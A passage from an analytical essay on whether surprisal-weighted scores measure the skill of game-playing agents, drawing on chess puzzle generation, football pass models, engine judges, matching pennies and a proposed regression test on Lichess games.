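This is the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning. The right-hand side is strategic advantage over the copycat, provided both players start from the same position against the same opponent. If each gain is weighted separately, the terms don't cancel, and the total no longer corresponds to anything a player can win.

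The weight can even turn a losing agent into a winner. Suppose that in another tenth of the positions the second move is a trap worth only 0.10. An agent finds the winning fourth move as often as the strong agent does, but always falls into the trap. Its plain gain is

0.1 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.40 = −0.020

so it does worse than the copycat. Its weighted score is

0.1 × 5.64 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.32 × 0.40 = +0.020

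because the win was more surprising than the larger loss. Now let the analyst record every move in one of eight equivalent wordings. This adds 3 bits to every surprisal, and the weighted score drops to −0.040 without any change in the agent's play.

The football model shows how large this effect could be. It divides the pitch into 104 by 68 cells, and the average pass has a surprisal of about 9 bits under its forecasts (assuming the paper reports log loss in natural logarithms, as is usual). Most of those bits come from the fineness of the grid. A coarser grid would lower the weight on every pass and could change how the players rank.

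The weight measures how far an agent's gains lay outside the predictor's expectations. If one agent gains 0.20 in a tenth of its positions through the move forecast at 0.20, and another gains just as much through the move forecast at 0.02, their results are equal but their weighted scores are 0.046 and 0.113. That difference would be useful to a coach deciding what to teach the predictor, or to someone trying to anticipate an opponent. For either purpose, giving the plain gain and the average surprisal of the moves that produced it as separate numbers is clearer than multiplying them.

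The combination also matches what people admire. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant and trained a neural network to recognise them. The network was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler model that used only a strong engine's estimate of the winning chances before and after the move was right 61 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced a weaker engine's estimate, one of the network's inputs, with the worst possible one and left the other inputs unchanged, the network's brilliance score rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small, but it fits the expectation that a good move looks more brilliant if a weaker player would have dismissed it.

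*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores language models by the harmonic mean of originality and quality, where originality is the share of word sequences that are new. Raising the sampling temperature improved the score until falling quality outweighed the added originality. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), so text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, as does text with the two values swapped. Treating these cases equally is reasonable for measuring novelty but would be a mistake for measuring capability, because an agent that always plays the expected winning move should rank above one that loses with unexpected moves.

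### Rewards for surprising chess puzzles

Feng and colleagues rewarded surprise and quality together because a good chess puzzle needs a solution that looks wrong but works. Their program generated positions and earned a reward of 1 for each that passed two tests. The best move had to beat the second best by at least 0.5 on a scale of winning chances from −1 to 1, and its counter-intuitiveness score had to be at least 0.1. Other legal positions earned 0, and illegal ones earned −2.

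They measured counter-intuitiveness by how deep Stockfish has to search before it first settles on the solution. A follow-up, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, writes the score as

0.8 × (depth/50) − 0.1 × (value of the captured piece/9)

A solution that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find it. The minimum rises to 13 for a solution that captures a queen, worth 9, which makes sense because players tend to look at captures first.

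This is the threshold method again, and it works better for puzzles than it did for the five agents. A puzzle's solution is by construction the engine's best move, so it can't be a blunder, and it doesn't matter that the method doesn't penalize blunders.

Feng and colleagues also tried a measure much closer to surprisal. AlphaZero assigns each move a probability before it searches and another after, so a sharp rise marks a move that was underrated before the search. They tested this on a small set of positions that people had sorted into counter-intuitive and ordinary. They scored each measure by its average precision, which is 1 if every counter-intuitive position ranks above every ordinary one. On the 41 test positions, a random ranking would average about 0.55. The measures based on AlphaZero's change in probability scored between 0.34 and 0.47, and Stockfish's search depth scored 0.74.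 With so few positions, the exact figures mean little. AlphaZero's initial probabilities are also those of a very strong player, and Feng and colleagues suggest trying a model of human play such as Maia instead.

Training with the reward raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22 percent to 2.5 percent. It also showed how a program can create surprise artificially. Without extra safeguards, the program produced the same high-scoring puzzle over and over and learned to give the defending side pointless checks, which make the position harder for an engine to resolve but no more interesting to a person.

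Eight strong players then rated puzzles from several sources on a scale of 0 to 3, without knowing the source of each puzzle. The generated puzzles chosen by the reward averaged 2.1 for creativity and ordinary Lichess puzzles averaged 1.7, although both groups had passed the same two tests. Puzzles that experienced players had helped select from the program's output averaged 2.5, so the reward evidently captured only part of what the raters meant by creative.

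Selkee and colleagues replaced the fixed reward with a graded one. A position that passes the quality and diversity checks earns 1 plus 20 times its counter-intuitiveness. A quiet solution found at depth 7 earns about 3.2, and one found at depth 20 earns 7.4. In two versions of their training, surprise and quality moved in opposite directions.

| | Positions with a clearly best move | Share of those that are counter-intuitive |
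|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 43.7% | 0.93% |
| First version | 38.0% | 2.23% |
| Second version | 66.2% | 0.36% |

### Who judges the moves

All of these scores rely on an estimate of what each move is worth. In football the estimate comes from a model of past matches, and in chess it comes from an engine stronger than any human. When the agent is stronger than every available evaluator, the evaluators will score its best moves as mistakes.

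Suppose the judge overlooks the win in the tenth position and gives the fourth move its usual value of 0.10. With the top move as the baseline, the strong agent's surprisal-weighted score falls from +0.11 to −0.23, while the noisy agent's score falls only from −0.17 to −0.19. The strong agent, the best of the five, now ranks below the noisy agent, which moves at random on a fifth of its turns. Without the surprisal weight, the two would tie at −0.04. The weight magnifies the judge's errors on unexpected moves, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

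An agent's own estimates are a poor test of whether its choices are good. Arbital points out that when Deep Blue picks a move, we learn that it estimated a higher probability of winning for that move than for any other. But this is true of any agent that plays the move it rates highest, however inaccurate its ratings are. By its own estimates, such an agent can never have a negative gain over any baseline.

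A better option is to have the judge search more. Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each professional Go move. Zaidi and Guerzhoy found that an engine searching only 10 positions tended to give brilliant moves low winning chances, and that its estimates rose as it searched up to 100,000. So if the estimated gain on an agent's surprising moves is still rising at the deepest search the analyst can run, it is probably too low. If it has levelled off, the estimate may be right, or the judge may be making an error that more search won't correct. Zaidi and Guerzhoy also searched with Maia, which plays at club level, and its estimates for the brilliant moves stayed well below the strong engine's even after 100,000 positions.

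If no judge is good enough, the analyst can play the position out many times after the agent's move and many times after the baseline move, then compare the average results to reduce the effect of luck. Without draws, it takes about 46 games with each move for the difference between a move worth 0.70 and one worth 0.50 to reach two standard errors. For a difference of 0.02, it takes about 5,000 games with each move.

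The result also depends on who plays the rest of the game. A sacrifice may win only if the next five moves are exact, and a weaker player who takes over after it will lose. Letting the agent continue after both moves avoids this problem, and is easy if the agent is a program. Its opponent still has to be good enough to punish mistakes, or a blunder and a sound move will get the same results.

The judge and the predictor can also make the same errors. Maia-3, as Monroe and colleagues describe it, predicts both the next move and the result of the game with a single network trained on human games. An analyst who used it as both predictor and judge might find that moves people rarely play also look bad, only because the network was trained on few examples of what happens after them. Many engines have a milder form of this problem. Leela's search follows its own move probabilities and mostly explores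 promising moves, so it examines improbable moves less thoroughly.

Starting the judge's search from the position after the agent's move removes that bias, because the judge then has to examine the move. Using a different kind of engine as the judge helps with the remaining bias. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues found that two Maia models can agree on as many as 79 percent of positions, far more than any version of Leela or Stockfish agreed with any other model. Models with the same design and similar training data are likely to overlook the same things, so Stockfish should be a better check on Leela than another version of Leela.

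### What an opponent gains from knowing more

Evaluating moves one at a time cannot measure the value of mixing, however accurate the evaluation is. By the indifference property, all actions in an equilibrium mix have the same expected value. A matching pennies player who flips a coin therefore gets the same score as one who alternates heads and tails, although an opponent can learn to beat only the player who alternates.

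To detect the difference, an analyst has to test the whole strategy. One way is to have the agent play under three conditions: its opponent knows nothing about it, knows its choice probabilities, or knows its next action. The opponent plays his equilibrium strategy when he knows nothing, and otherwise plays the best response to what he knows. The table gives the matcher's average gain in pennies per round.

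| How the matcher plays | Opponent knows nothing | Opponent knows her probabilities | Opponent knows her next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Heads 60% of the time | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Always heads | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The drop from the first column to the second is what a player loses when an opponent can exploit her habits. The drop from the second to the third is what she gains by keeping each choice secret. The player who flips a fair coin loses nothing through her habits and gains a penny per round from secrecy. The reverse is true for the player who always shows heads, because an opponent who knows her habits already knows each choice.

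Penalty kicks give less extreme numbers. By Palacios-Huerta's averages, a kicker who plays the equilibrium mix scores 79.6 percent of the time, whether or not the keeper knows the mix. He scores only 65.4 percent of the time against a keeper who knows where each shot will go, so hiding the direction of each shot raises his scoring rate by about 14 percentage points.

The test also shows when randomness is worthless. A chess program that picks at random among equally good moves loses nothing if its opponent learns which one is coming, so the extra surprisal gives it no advantage. However, if a program always replies in the same way, an opponent with a copy of it can search for a line that beats it and play that line in every game. Varying its moves would protect the program from this, even though chess players take turns.

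The first column depends on the opponent's play as well as the agent's. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time instead of following the equilibrium, a player who always chooses paper earns 0.25 points per round under the first condition and −1 under the other two. An analyst needs the first column to see that she exploits this opponent well, and one of the others to see that she is easy to exploit.

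The three-way comparison is an illustration, but its middle column is an old measure, the amount a strategy guarantees in von Neumann's theorem. Two of the language-model experiments described earlier approximate it, one by using a program that could see the model's move probabilities and the other by estimating what an opponent could gain from learning the model's habits. An opponent that learns from data may miss some habits, so the loss it inflicts is a lower limit on what the model could lose. In the third condition, the agent has to commit to its action before the opponent sees it, and mustn't know that the opponent will see it, because knowing might change its choice.

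### Whether surprisal predicts results once quality is known

It is still possible that surprisal contains information about capability that value estimates miss. A regression can test this on a large collection of games:

result = a + b × move quality + c × surprisal + d × expected score + error

Quality and surprisal are each averaged for a player over one game, and the expected score comes from the two players' ratings. If c is zero, surprisal adds no information once quality is known.

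Shin and colleagues ran a similar regression, but they used novelty to explain the quality of Go moves and didn't look at who won. This leaves open whether a novel move improves a player's chance of winning more than an ordinary move of the same quality does. It might, if the opponent has never studied the position and replies badly.

Chess has suitable data. Maia-3 conditions on both players' ratings, so its surprisal already allows for what players of that strength usually do. Monroe and colleagues trained it on Lichess games played from January 2023 to July 2025, so the test should use later games, which it can't have memorised. They also discarded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, and the test should do the same, because time pressure could make a player both more erratic and more likely to lose. A player who is already losing may try odd moves out of desperation, so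 the equation should also include the engine's evaluation of the positions she faced. If a one-standard-deviation increase in surprisal changed the average result by one percentage point, it would take about 10,000 games for the effect to reach two standard errors, and Lichess could easily supply that many.

Errors in the judge's estimates of quality can make surprisal seem to affect results when it doesn't. Suppose that results depend only on true quality, that the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, and that surprisal and true quality have a correlation of −0.3. If every variable except the judge's estimate is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the true coefficients are 1 for quality and 0 for surprisal, but the regression would give 0.48 and −0.16. Surprisal would seem to hurt players only because surprising moves tend to be bad and the judge misses some of how bad they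 are. If the surprisal coefficient c moves towards zero when the judge searches more deeply, judge error is the likely explanation.

If an agent is stronger than its judge, the error could go the other way. The judge would underrate some of the agent's surprising moves, making c positive. But c could also be positive because surprise unsettles opponents, which is a real advantage but may not last once they have seen the moves before. The analyst could check by repeating the test against a chess engine, which is unaffected by surprise and doesn't rely on having studied similar positions. If c stays positive there and shrinks as the judge improves, surprisal was standing in for quality that the weaker judge missed.
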